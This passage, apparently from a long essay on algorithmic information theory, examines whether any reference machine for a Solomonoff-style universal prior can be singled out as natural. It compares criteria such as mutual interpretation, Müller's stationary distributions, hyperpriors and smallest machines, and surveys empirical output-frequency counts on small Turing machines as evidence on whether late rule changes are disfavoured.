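One approximation can give positive probability to a sequence that another rules out, whether the two come from a natural and a gruesome machine or from two ways of limiting the search on the same machine. The theorem that would guarantee that they converge then no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if $p$ gives positive probability to something that $p'$ rules out, then $p$ must also give positive probability to the two becoming as far apart as possible on the same evidence.

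Defenders can keep convergence by accepting an incomputable prior that nobody can use, or they can use an approximation and lose the guarantee that evidence removes the dependence on the machine. They could try to restore the guarantee by requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but Neth replies that this assumes more about the world than that it is computable, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. They could also say that the incomputable prior gives an agent's real probabilities and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior.

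I think the argument is correct, but it has limited practical importance for P and S. Losing the guarantee means only that two approximations *may* stay apart. Switching models also take little compute, since a program can keep a counter, or advance a busy beaver machine by one step, at each time step. A reasonable limit on running time therefore doesn't exclude them. Two computable mixtures that both include P and a model for every switching time will each converge if one of these models is true. They may still give very different odds before the switch, as the incomputable priors do.

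After finitely many green emeralds, convergence gives no reason to expect the next one to be green. Neth mentions this short-run problem, crediting the philosopher Adam Elga, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. For switching models it is the more serious difficulty, because it remains even for someone who can compute the prior exactly.

### What convergence justifies

Sterkenburg accepts Neth's point and takes the criticism of approximations further. For any computable prediction method, we can define a universal machine that runs only that method within some finite limit. The method then counts as an approximation to a universal predictor, even if it expects every pattern to break at step T. Advice to approximate universal prediction therefore rules out no computable prediction method unless it specifies the machine.

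A mixture's extra loss relative to any computable rival is limited by a constant. This guarantee is stronger than convergence because it holds on every sequence, including those that no program generates. Sterkenburg compares it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which is that induction succeeds if any method does. But the mixture isn't one of the computable methods, so nobody could choose it in place of one. Enlarging the class of allowed methods doesn't help, because versions of Putnam's construction work at higher levels of computability too.

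Both guarantees follow from dominance, and dominance needs only positive weights. They therefore hold whether a prior gives switching models less weight or more. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds to the explanation of why universal predictors succeed.

Even the link between a program's weight and its length is optional. One could fill the program tape by flipping a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, instead of a fair coin. Ten ones then have a probability of about 0.35, and ten zeros have a probability of $10^{-10}$, although both strings have ten bits. Sterkenburg's representation theorem shows that, across all suitable universal machines, such biased coins produce exactly the same class of priors as fair ones. A prior that seems to reward short programs on one machine can therefore also arise on another from a rule that isn't about length.

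## Can any reference machine be singled out as natural?

Calling V contrived is a valid objection only if V fails a test that ordinary machines pass. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) lists a formal definition of "natural" Turing machines among the open problems of universal induction, and proposals from 2026 still work around this problem rather than solve it.

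The definition of universality might provide a test. Some textbooks count any additively optimal machine as universal, while others require universality by adjunction, but Bauwens and colleagues proved that the stricter definition allows the same length functions. On any optimal machine, a program that starts with a long enough row of zeros is never the shortest program for anything, because the row itself has a shorter description. We can therefore use a universal machine to run all such programs, which makes the combined machine universal by adjunction without changing any description length. This proof is for plain complexity, where some universal machines give every string an even description length and others give every string an odd one. V meets the stricter requirement, so a test that excludes V has to use something other than universality.

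### Short interpreters in both directions

Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) assumes that any two natural systems can run each other's programs with a short interpreter. We can turn this into a test by choosing a machine U and a limit of B bits. Another machine is acceptable if it and U can each run the other's programs with an interpreter of at most B bits.

Leike and Hutter consider the two directions separately, and each one prevents a different kind of bias. If U needs few bits to run another machine's programs, no string has a much shorter program on that machine than on U. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example that doesn't meet this condition. His rigged machine prints one particular string of a million random bits when its program is the single bit 0, and when a program starts with 1, it runs the rest as U would. The rigged machine needs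 one bit to run U's programs, but U needs about a million bits to run the rigged machine's programs, because the interpreter has to contain the string.

The other half of the test rules out machines that make everything else longer. The machine from an earlier section, which puts a thousand ones before each of U's programs, fails this half even though U can interpret it with a fairly short program.

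A machine that passes both halves can shift the gap between P and S by at most 2B bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies predictors trained to approximate a universal prior, expresses this limit as a factor. If every model's description length differs by at most $c$ bits between two machines, then every model's prior weight differs by a factor of at most $4^c$. One factor of $2^c$ comes from the difference in length, and the other from rescaling the weights to sum to one. Such constants may be large, according to the paper, because they grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter. For $c = 20$ the factor is about a trillion, enough to cancel a 40-bit preference for P.

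It is hard to decide where to set B. U needs at least 39 bits to run V's programs and at least 40 to run those of V′, the machine that always inverts from step T on. A limit of 38 bits therefore excludes both, but it would probably exclude most ordinary languages too. The universal programs that Tromp measured take hundreds of bits, so interpreters between independently designed languages may well need as many. A limit of 300 bits would admit such languages, but probably also V and V′, whose interpreters need little more than the number T and a loop that flips bits.

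The more basic difficulty is that the test needs a first machine to measure from. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the sensible choice would be the most natural machine, and that this is circular. One might try to avoid naming a first machine by asking only for a group whose members can all interpret one another within B bits. That doesn't help either. Suppose X is a member of a group around U, so that some string $\alpha$ satisfies $U(\alpha p) = X(p)$ for every program $p$. Inverting both sides from step T on gives

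$$V'(\alpha p) = W(X(p)).$$

The same $\alpha$ therefore lets V′ run the programs of X's inverted twin. Every group around U has a mirror image around V′ with the same interpreter lengths. If P is shorter than S throughout the first group, it is longer than S throughout the second, and both groups satisfy the condition equally well.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that a fixed reference point is useful even if it isn't the best one, since any intuitively natural machine will give about the same lengths. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes agreeing on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their own languages by storing interpreters as side information that the agreed machine can read, and the paper's bounds include the effect of this information. If everyone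 agreed on U, a person who preferred the language of V′ would have to store an interpreter of at least 40 bits, which would show in the bounds. This would make a preference for switching at T visible, but it wouldn't show that U was the right machine to agree on.

### Letting the machines weight one another

Müller tried to avoid choosing a first machine by giving every universal machine a weight. He started from the asymmetry between the rigged machine and U. If unnatural machines are generally hard for others to emulate, then machines that emulate one another at random should rarely end up emulating unnatural ones.

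The construction is a random walk over universal machines, starting from any one of them. Each step feeds the current machine one bit, after which it behaves like the machine that does with a program $p$ what the current one does with that bit followed by $p$. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is again universal. If both do, a fair coin decides between them; if only one does, the walk takes it.

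If the walk settled down, each machine U would come up in a fixed share $\mu(U)$ of the steps, whatever the starting point. These shares form what is called a stationary distribution. Müller wanted to use them to average the universal probabilities of a string $s$ over all machines:

$$P(s) = \sum_{U} \mu(U)\, P_U(s).$$

A simplified case with only two machines shows why this looked promising. Let the chance of moving from one machine to the other be $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest interpreter. The walk then leaves the rigged machine half the time but enters it from U with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. In the long run it spends about $2^{-999{,}999}$ times as long on the rigged machine as on U, so the rigged machine has almost no influence on the average. If V is paired with U instead, leaving V takes 5 bits and entering it takes at least 39, so the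 walk spends at most $2^{-34}$ times as long on V as on U, or about one part in 17 billion.

The mirror argument shows, however, that U and V′ need equally long interpreters for each other, so each gets half the steps. One machine gives P a trillion times the weight of S, and the other does the reverse, so P and S have equal weight in the average.

### Why the walk never settles

No stationary distribution exists on the full set of universal machines. Müller proves this with a machine $M_1$ that cuts its input into blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. $M_1$ counts the blocks, ignoring their contents, until one consists only of zeros. It then runs everything after that block as a program for U.

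Let $M_i$ be the machine that $M_1$ has become after $i-1$ blocks, none of them all zeros. Each $M_i$ is universal, because $i$ zeros turn it into U. But a random block of $i$ bits is all zeros with a probability of only $2^{-i}$. Otherwise the walk moves on to $M_{i+1}$, which is harder to leave. The probability that a walk starting at $M_1$ stays on this path forever is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289.$$

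About half the walks leave at the first block. A walk that reaches $M_5$ has a 6% chance of ever leaving, and one that reaches $M_{10}$ has a 0.2% chance. Since every universal machine can reach $M_1$, the walk eventually stops returning to any given machine, so each machine's long-run share is zero.

Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because each $M_i$ mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself. The construction shows that unnatural machines can be easy to reach. Each string that leads from $M_1$ to $M_{10}$ has 45 bits, but a large share of all 45-bit strings lead there.

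The walk can settle if it is confined to a smaller set of machines. In Müller's example, all the machines share a reset word, a fixed string $u$ of at least two bits. Whenever $u$ appears in the input, the machine stops its current computation and runs the rest of the input as a program for one chosen universal machine. From any point, the next few bits are $u$ with probability at least $2^{-|u|}$, so the walk keeps returning to the chosen machine. With a two-bit reset word, the set's version of that machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight. But someone has to choose the machine, and they could just as well choose V′.

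### Renaming the outputs

Müller's most important result for P and S is a symmetry result about sets of machines that have a stationary distribution. It applies to any computable rule that rearranges the finite strings one-to-one. If applying the rule or its inverse to the outputs of any machine in the set always gives a machine in the set, then a string and its rearranged version have the same probability.

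W is such a rule. It turns a row of $n$ zeros into T zeros followed by ones, and applying it again restores the zeros. In a set that contains the inverted twin of every machine, the records that P and S predict are equally probable, however much longer S is than P on U. A fully even-handed average over such machines wouldn't penalise the switch.

If the set is closed in this way for every switching time, all strings of the same length must have the same probability. This is because inverting a string from step T on, and then again from step T+1 on, changes only the bit at step T, and combining such changes can turn any string into any other of the same length. A predictor based on this average would give even odds on the next bit after a million zeros. To learn anything, a prior has to treat some sequences differently from their inverted versions, so it can't be neutral between all the machines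 that differ by such an inversion.

If the set isn't closed under W, we can apply W to every machine in it. Müller proves that the new set also has a stationary distribution, in which each string and its inverted version have swapped probabilities. If P is a million times as probable as S under the original set, the ratio is reversed under the new one. So no single set can be the natural one to restrict the walk to.

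He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because the same ambiguity arises in how strings describe objects. For example, an encoding of the state of a box of gas can list the positions before the velocities or after them. If both encodings are one-to-one and computable, a computable rearrangement of strings turns either into the other, and the two may give the same gas different complexities. This restates Goodman's argument about "green" and "grue" as a theorem. For the lamp, one encoding writes 0 for green throughout, and another writes 0 for green until March and 1 for green afterwards.

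The theorems support a narrower conclusion than Müller's. They apply to any criterion that depends only on how machines imitate one another, because W preserves all those relations, but they don't rule out a criterion that also depends on what the symbols stand for or how a machine is built. As far as we know, a camera that reversed its labels in March would need a clock. That is a reason to prefer the ordinary encoding, but it relies on knowledge of the physical world that a universal prior was not supposed to need.

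### Averaging with chosen weights

One can also average over machines by choosing the weights directly instead of deriving them from a random walk. Young defines a *hyperprior* that gives every universal machine a positive weight, and uses these weights to mix the machines' priors. Universality is undecidable, so no algorithm can list exactly the universal machines, but Young shows that the hyperprior can cover all Turing machines without changing the class of resulting priors.

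Averages of this kind are exactly the priors of single universal machines, which are the ordinary universal mixtures. In the proof, for example, the prior of V′ is an average that puts nearly all the weight on a slightly altered version of that prior and spreads the rest over everything else. Averaging therefore excludes no machine unless there is a separate reason for choosing particular weights.

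Young wants data to change the weights. The model learns from a collection of separate sequences, and each one shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well. Suppose U and V′ start with equal weight, and the first sequence consists of zeros well past step T. V′ gave this sequence about a trillionth of the probability that U gave it, so U now has nearly all of their combined weight. When the second sequence begins, the average already gives a low probability to a change at step T. A single sequence can't achieve this, because the odds between P and S stay fixed until step T. But if T is later than the end of every recorded sequence, the weights of U and V′ remain equal. Young's bound on the total error also depends on how much weight the hyperprior gave to the true source of the sequences, so choosing weights over machines has replaced choosing a single machine.

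### An encoding with nothing built in

Rathmanner and Hutter informally define a natural machine as one without extreme biases, meaning that no arbitrary, intuitively complex string looks simple on it. They compare a biased machine to a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware, and suggest assembly language as a fairly unbiased standard. If a language has a short name for a long string, a program that uses the name must contain the whole string once it is translated into assembly.

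By this standard, V hides the switching time T, which would reappear in a translation of its programs. If T has a million random digits, the bias is extreme. If T is an arbitrary number near a million, V hides about 20 bits, and it isn't obvious that this counts as extreme. If T is $10^{100}$, V hides no intuitively complex string to object to.

Assembly language doesn't always favour the plain model either. One switching model gets a shortcut from 32-bit registers, which are ordinary hardware, so a search for suspicious content wouldn't find it.

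Rathmanner and Hutter think a natural encoding may be easier to argue for than a natural machine, since choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding, though they accept that the core problem remains. A row of ones and Bédard's compact code contain nothing specific to P or S, yet the two codes gave very different gaps for the same list of machines. Swapping P and S on that list would reverse the sign of the gap in both codes.

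They also suggest reducing the effect of the choice by placing all existing scientific knowledge before the data. A machine can be chosen to force a particular continuation of a short record, but its influence fades as the record grows. This helps against machines whose priors poorly match regularities science has already tested. It doesn't help choose between P and S if T is still in the future, because both models fit all existing records equally well.

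### The smallest machine

A list of machines needs some order, and size seems the least arbitrary one. The smallest universal machine would then be the natural choice, since a small table of rules is too short to encode a long arbitrary number.

But a machine's size can be measured by its number of internal states, its number of tape symbols, or the number of entries in its table, which is the product of the other two. Of the universal machines known by 2009, Yurii Rogozhin's machine with two states and 18 symbols had the fewest states. Among those with only two symbols, the smallest was a 15-state machine by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods. Their machine with six states and four symbols has fewer table entries than either, 24 compared with 36 and 30. If each entry specifies a symbol, a direction and a next state, these three tables take about 222, 177 and 134 bits. Counting bits doesn't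 single out one machine either, because Rogozhin also found a universal machine with four states and six symbols, whose table takes the same 134 bits.

These machines imitate tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. The machines are small partly because each program is translated into that form before it runs. If the translation multiplies the length of every program, it also multiplies the gap between P and S, as in the earlier Python example. Rules that read raw bits would avoid the translation but make the machine larger.

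Another measure of size is the length of a self-interpreter, a program with which a language runs its own programs. Tromp's self-interpreter for binary lambda calculus is 232 bits long, and its length is informative because it has to decode a term and evaluate it. If we only count the bits a machine needs before one of its own programs, the answer is zero for every machine. Müller also uses a universal machine that ignores a leading 0 and runs the rest of the program, so the 0 is an explicit one-bit self-interpreter. Any string that makes U run its own programs does the same for V′, so this measure can't distinguish U from V′.

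Counting table entries can separate U from V′. V′ inverts its output from an arbitrary step T on, so it needs extra states to store T and count up to it, and it won't be the smallest machine. This assumes that we read the output tape in the ordinary way, but Müller notes that there are several inequivalent ways to read a Turing machine's output. If we read every symbol from step T on as its opposite, U's own table becomes a table for V′, with no extra states. The ordinary reading is surely more sensible, but not because of the size of the table.

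Excluding V′ also doesn't establish that the smallest machine favours P. Which of P and S it favours depends on the lengths of its shortest programs for them, and a table with few entries may still contain an accidental shortcut for one particular switch.

In practice, people have chosen small machines for convenience. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the Legg–Hutter score into an actual test, states that no canonical universal machine exists and that the choice can noticeably affect the results. If the reference machine is complex, the paper recommends one that closely resembles the structure of the real world, since the agents are meant to be useful there. But such machines are much harder to develop, so its first tests use a very simple one. A machine modelled on the world would also have to reflect how often rules in the world change, which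 is partly what the choice between P and S is about.

### Excluding machines that misbehave

Leike and Hutter suggest starting with unnatural machines, which a future definition of a natural machine should exclude. They count the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors as unnatural because those machines make AIXI behave absurdly. Leike adds the machine behind the Gödel prior.

The indifference machine has a defect that doesn't depend on the agent. Its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, and its rules depend on that lifetime. The dogmatic machine has no such defect, since it needs very few bits to run U's programs. Excluding it by name achieves little, because changing the policy $\pi$ or the value of $\varepsilon$ gives another dogmatic machine.

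If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the Gödel machine has the same description lengths as U, so a definition of naturalness based on those lengths can't exclude the Gödel machine while keeping U. A definition that did so would have to depend on how a machine is described as well as on what it computes.

Whether a reference machine misbehaves also depends on which world the agent is in. A dogmatic prior that ties the agent to a very good policy would do little harm, and if some action really leads to a reward of 0 forever, a prior that makes the agent strongly avoid it is an advantage. In the running pair, V makes a bad prediction at step T if P is true, and U makes one if S is true. Before step T, we can identify V as the misbehaving machine only by assuming that P is true.

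Another option is to stop looking for a natural machine. *Realism about the external world* counts a result as a prediction of its theory only if the result holds for every universal machine. That includes eventual convergence on an endless run of zeros, but not the probability of a 1 at any particular step or which of P and S has the shorter description.

### The criteria side by side

In the table, U is a machine on which S is 40 bits longer than P. V and V′ are the machines that favour S.

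| Criterion | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Does it exclude a machine that favours S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality by adjunction | Lengths up to a constant | The size of the constant | No, V qualifies |
| Interpreters of at most B bits in both directions | The gap, to within 2B bits of its value on the first machine | The first machine and B | V and V′ if U comes first and B is below 39; not if V′ comes first |
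| An agreed machine | One set of lengths for everyone | Why people should agree on that machine | Only if they agree on one that favours P |
| Müller's stationary distribution | Weights for all machines, if it existed | Which smaller set of machines to use | No, P and S tie in a set closed under W, and otherwise a mirror-image set reverses the odds |
| A hyperprior over machines | A way to learn the weights from earlier sequences | The starting weights | Not in advance, but sequences that continue unchanged past T count against it |
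| An encoding with nothing built in | No short programs for long arbitrary strings | What counts as arbitrary, and which code to use | Yes if T is long and arbitrary; not if T is a round number or a register width |
| The smallest machine | A few candidates | The measure of size, the input format and how to read the output | V′ for arbitrary T, if we read the output in the ordinary way; accidental shortcuts remain possible |
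| Excluding machines that misbehave | The status of the machines named | All other machines | Only if we already know that P is true |
| Only what holds on every machine | Long-run predictions | Which model is shorter, and every prediction at a particular step | No, it gives no verdict on the pair |

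## Do simple machines agree when their outputs are counted?

The criteria above are based on how machines are defined. One can also run huge numbers of small programs, count how often each output appears, and check whether the same outputs are common across different kinds of machine. If they are, ordinary machines may share a bias towards plain models, even though universality doesn't require one.

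### Running every small Turing machine

Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, ran all 11,019,960,576 Turing machines with four states and two symbols. Each machine starts on a tape filled with a single symbol, and its output is the stretch of tape that its head has visited by the time it halts. No four-state machine that halts takes more than 107 steps, so any machine still running after that will never halt. About 27% of the machines halted, and together they produced every string of up to eight bits.

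Delahaye and Zenil turn each frequency into a description length by taking its negative logarithm, so a string that one in 1,024 halting machines prints gets a length of 10 bits. They justify this with Levin's coding theorem. But the theorem applies to a universal machine, and a finite list of tables isn't one, so their results estimate description length by analogy.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) extended the count to five states. There are $22^{10}$ such machines, about 26.6 trillion. Symmetry and quick tests for machines that obviously never halt eliminated much of the computation, and the rest took 18 days on 25 processors. The machines printed 99,608 different strings of up to 49 bits, including every string shorter than 12 bits.

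At the time, nobody had proved how long a five-state machine can run before halting, so Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped every machine after 500 steps. To check this cut-off, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500. They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated that the cut-off misses a share of about $6 \times 10^{-173}$ of the halting machines. That estimate must be too low, given those 50 machines, but the true share is still tiny. The bbchallenge Collaboration (2025) has since proved, in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, that the longest run before halting is 47,176,870 steps, so an exact count is now possible in principle. It would hardly change the frequencies of short strings. The cut-off matters more for late switches, because a machine needs many steps to print a long regular sequence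 before changing its behaviour.

### Strings that change once

The seven-bit strings allow a rough comparison of P with S. The table gives each string's extra length over 0000000 in the four-state count, and its rank in both counts among the groups of equally frequent strings.

| String | Changes of symbol | Extra bits, four states | Rank of 36, four states | Rank of 31, five states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
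| 0101010 | 6 | 0.65 | 2 | 3 |
| 0000001 | 1 | 0.89 | 3 | 2 |
| 0000110 | 2 | 1.61 | 7 | 9 |
| 0000011 | 1 | 2.35 | 17 | 7 |
| 0000111 | 1 | 2.96 | 28 | 23 |
| 0001011 | 3 | 3.54 | 36 | 31 |

The constant string is the most common in both counts, but the number of changes is otherwise a poor guide to frequency. A string that alternates throughout is far more common than one that changes once in the middle. The effect of a second change also differs between the counts. The string 0000110, which changes twice, is more common than 0000011, which changes once, with four states but less common with five.

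In the four-state count, the six strings that go from zeros to ones exactly once are together about 1.7 times as frequent as 0000000. A mixture predictor and a MAP predictor would therefore use the same table differently, as they did for switching models in general.

The high rank of 0000001 is partly due to how these machines halt. The last table entry a machine uses writes a symbol and stops. Changing only that symbol gives another machine on the list, which runs the same way but prints the string with one bit inverted. If the head stops at the end of a row of zeros, the second machine prints a 1 there. This change needs no extra state or test, so 0000111 is a better guide to how much complexity a lasting change of rule adds.

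Even 0000111 is a doubtful stand-in for S. P never stops, but a machine that prints exactly seven zeros has to stop after the seventh, so it needs a stopping condition much as S needs a switching time. The counts also don't depend on the direction of time, because symmetries in the list of machines give a string, its mirror image and the version with 0s and 1s swapped the same frequency. A switch after one symbol, 0111111, therefore has the same frequency as a switch after six, 0000001.

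### How far different machines agree

Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared the four-state and five-state rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.93 for the 1,832 strings that appear in both counts. Some of this agreement comes from length alone, because both rankings mostly put shorter strings first. The estimated description lengths differed by at most 5.02 bits, and the researchers interpret such differences as the size of a compiler between the two distributions. But a compiler constant has to cover all strings, and the 5.02-bit maximum covers only those that four-state machines can print. Both counts also use the same kind of machine.

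*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* compares the 256 simplest cellular automata with the 4,096 Turing machines that have two states and no halting state. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each according to its own value and its neighbours' values. For strings of 4 to 12 bits, the rank correlations were between 0.44 and 0.94. The paper first groups every string with its mirror image and its inverted version, which leaves few items to rank. At 12 bits there are 1,056 groups, but the correlation covers only 11.

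Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, sampled 2,000 three-state Turing machines, 2,000 cellular automata with a slightly wider neighbourhood, and 2,000 tag systems, and ran each for 100 steps. The correlation between Turing machines and cellular automata was 0.37 for four-bit strings and 0.03 for seven-bit strings. The correlation between tag systems and either of the others never exceeded 0.23. Soler-Toscano and colleagues cite this work for an "important agreement" between formalisms, which these numbers don't support. The correlations are weak evidence for a common order, though they may understate the agreement because Zenil and Delahaye ranked mirror images separately and many frequencies were nearly tied.

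For switching models, it is more informative to compare two particular strings across machines:

| Machines | Occurrences of 0000 for each 0001 | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machines, 3 states | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Turing machines, 4 states | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Turing machines, 5 states | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Cellular automata, 2,000 sampled | 20 | 4.3 |

All four favour the string without a change, but the gap ranges from a fraction of a bit to more than four bits. Most of this variation probably comes from how the experiments read the output. For the three Turing machine rows, the experiments counted the complete outputs of halting machines. For cellular automata, Zenil and Delahaye cut the final row into overlapping pieces of four cells and counted the pieces. A row of a hundred zeros followed by a hundred ones contains 97 pieces that read 0000 and one that reads 0001, so it adds 97 times as much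 to the count for "no change" as to the count for "change", even though it does change.

The counting method can reverse which string is more common. Six two-state Turing machines produce 001 as their complete output, and four produce 000. The 2008 comparison instead counted short pieces of the tape, a method that *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) describes. By that count, 000 was more than a hundred times as common as 001 for two-state machines.

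*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* conjectures that the string rankings from Turing machines and cellular automata converge as the machines grow, and proposes to call a machine natural if it nearly preserves the common order. This test can't exclude V′, which inverts its output from step T on. If T is a million, V′ prints the same thing as U for every output of up to a million bits, so the two machines rank 12-bit strings identically.

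Agreement on short strings doesn't require universal machines. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, counted the outputs of weaker systems, including 40,000 sets of grammar rules and finite-state transducers, which turn one string into another using a fixed number of states and no other memory. They report that the rankings correlate with those of Turing machines, and that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60% of the bias in even the weakest systems. But a transducer with a fixed number of states can't count to an arbitrary T unless its input guides it. Some of the systems whose rankings agree therefore lack a compact counter, the feature that lets a short program switch its behaviour late.

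The machines also have a common design. Each starts from an almost uniform tape or row, so a run of zeros may be background that the program never changed. Each applies the same small table of rules at every step, with no access to a clock. Zenil and Delahaye took the formats for all three machine types from one book, Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*. People who expect rules to stay the same over time designed these machines, so the agreement between the machines may partly reflect that expectation.

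### Maps that favour simple outputs

A related line of work replaces programs with other systems that turn inputs into outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider a map with randomly drawn inputs and limit the probability of an output $x$:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(x)$ is an estimate of the output's description length, usually from a compression program, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the bound works remarkably well for the map from RNA sequences to folded shapes, systems of differential equations, a model of financial trading, and the map from a neural network's parameters to the function it computes. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional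 complexity* adds protein structures and other dynamical systems to the list. Nobody has yet determined which systems show the bias, as *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* acknowledges.

The bound is an upper limit on an output's probability, and Dingle and colleagues find that a random input usually gives an output whose probability is close to that limit. Many simple outputs nevertheless have probabilities far below it. The 2019 paper shows that these outputs come from unusually simple inputs, which are few, so the outputs have little probability in total. The bound therefore implies that complex outputs are rare, but it can't be used to rank two simple outputs, such as a constant sequence and one with a single change.

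Suppose a map prints sequences of 1,000 symbols, $a$ is 1, and a switch at an arbitrary position adds only the 10 bits that specify the position. The upper bound on the probability of each switching sequence is then about a thousand times lower than the bound for the constant sequence. But there are about a thousand switching sequences, so the bound allows them about as much total probability as the constant sequence.

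The bound also assumes a simple map. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) explains that an arbitrarily complex map could give any output any probability. This condition, like the earlier standard of an encoding with nothing built in, still allows a map that inverts its output from a round number on.

### Networks trained on random computation

Neural networks can learn an approximate universal prior from the outputs of random programs. In 2024, Grau-Moya and others trained sequence predictors on the output of a universal Turing machine fed random bits. The learned prior depends on the machine, because the network learns the regularities that that machine's programs tend to print.

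In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) instead passed random characters several times through neural networks with random weights, then trained a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, on the output. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. It outperformed a simple statistical predictor on some of the datasets but not all.

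One pattern Bloem expects to carry over to other data is that a character's frequency early in a string is a reasonable guide to its frequency later. This preference for rules that stay the same comes from random networks as well as from small Turing machines. But the tests measure average performance, and one missed switch hardly affects the average over a long string, so they don't measure how much probability the trained model assigns to a change after a long regular run.

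### A count that would test the question

A direct test would count programs that print a long regular run and then depart from it. Take a reference machine whose programs can print forever, and run every program of up to $L$ bits. Keep those that print at least $N$ symbols, starting with $n$ zeros, and give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. The quantity of interest is

$$q(n,N) = \frac{\text{weight of the kept programs that print a 1 before step } N}{\text{weight of all kept programs}}.$$

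Without the limit on length, this is a mixture's probability, after $n$ zeros, that the zeros end before step $N$, given that the output reaches that step. The length of the shortest departing program is also worth recording, because a MAP predictor depends on it. Repeating the count on several machines would show whether $q$ falls similarly on each as $n$ grows.

The run of zeros should be much longer than the longest program, so that no program can simply list them. For example, $n$ could be a thousand and $N$ a million. Testing other regular beginnings, such as 0101 repeated, would show whether the result is due to a blank tape. The weights should depend on each program's length in bits, since a plain count of Turing machine tables gives extra weight to larger machines.

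Such a count would probably miss most deliberate switches. The five-state experiment covered tables of about 45 bits. A run of similar size in binary lambda calculus would include the program given earlier for P, which has 35 bits. The shortest program given for S has 88 bits, which is far too long for such a run. The departures that the count could find are mostly accidental, where a short program's ordinary operation produces a late change, as when a register overflows. The earlier bound on wrappers doesn't cover these cases, so a count would add something that the theory doesn't provide.

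The choice of $N$ matters more here than the 500-step cut-off did for short strings. If $N$ is a million, a program that uses the five-state busy beaver as its clock would count as plain, although it switches later. The measured $q$ includes only departures before step $N$, and raising $N$ can't settle every case, because nobody knows whether programs like the one based on Antihydra ever depart.

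V could serve as a control. If its switching time lies between $n$ and $N$, and U gives departures almost no weight, $q$ on V should be about 16/17, or 94%. Measuring that value would show that the count can detect a biased machine. But if V switches after step $N$, its programs print the same symbols as U's throughout the experiment, and $q$ is almost the same on both machines.

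## Can a machine-dependent prior be justified for an agent?

Even if a count like this showed that all ordinary machines give late departures little weight, an agent's designer would still need a reason to use an ordinary machine, because V and V′ are universal too. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai (2012) found it confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses, has a free parameter, and asked whether this makes complexity subjective. Defenders of the prior disagree about the answer and justify the choice of machine in different ways.

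### Simplicity as an objective matter

Objectivists hold that the universal prior formalizes Occam's razor, and that the choice of machine matters too little to undermine this. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write in their standard textbook that low Kolmogorov complexity gives "an objective and absolute definition of 'simplicity'". Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, extracts the following argument from such writings. Universal predictors favour sequences that compress well. By Solomonoff's theorem, their predictions converge to the truth whenever a computable process generates the data, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

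Sterkenburg replies that the conclusion of this argument only restates its assumptions. The convergence guarantee needs only positive weights, so we can restate the argument without mentioning simplicity, as the claim that a predictor built on the assumption that the data come from a process in its class will succeed if that assumption is true.

Machine-independent simplicity also doesn't distinguish P from S. For any finite sequence, we can choose a machine that makes it as simple as we like, so Sterkenburg argues that the notion could apply only to infinite sequences, where it means that some machine compresses them in the long run. P and S are equally simple by that standard because each has a fixed program that prints it, so the number of program bits per printed symbol tends to zero for both.

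A participant in the discussion of Dai's post thought that calling complexity subjective was like calling the running time of the sorting algorithm Quicksort subjective because nobody has specified a programming language. The comparison holds for theorems about growth, since Quicksort takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps on average in any reasonable language, just as description lengths on two machines agree up to a constant. But whether Quicksort sorts a particular list in one second or two depends on the language and the computer, and the odds between P and S similarly depend on the reference machine.

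Objectivists can also point to the amount of data an agent receives. A person who takes in ten megabytes a second for thirty years receives about $7.6 \times 10^{16}$ bits. An interpreter of 100,000 bits, at the top of the range of estimates given earlier, is roughly a trillionth of that size. Another participant in the same discussion remarked that it takes only a thousand bits of data to offset a thousand bits of improbability. This is true when the competing models give the data different probabilities. But P and S give the same probability to everything before step T, so data from before then can't offset any difference between their priors.

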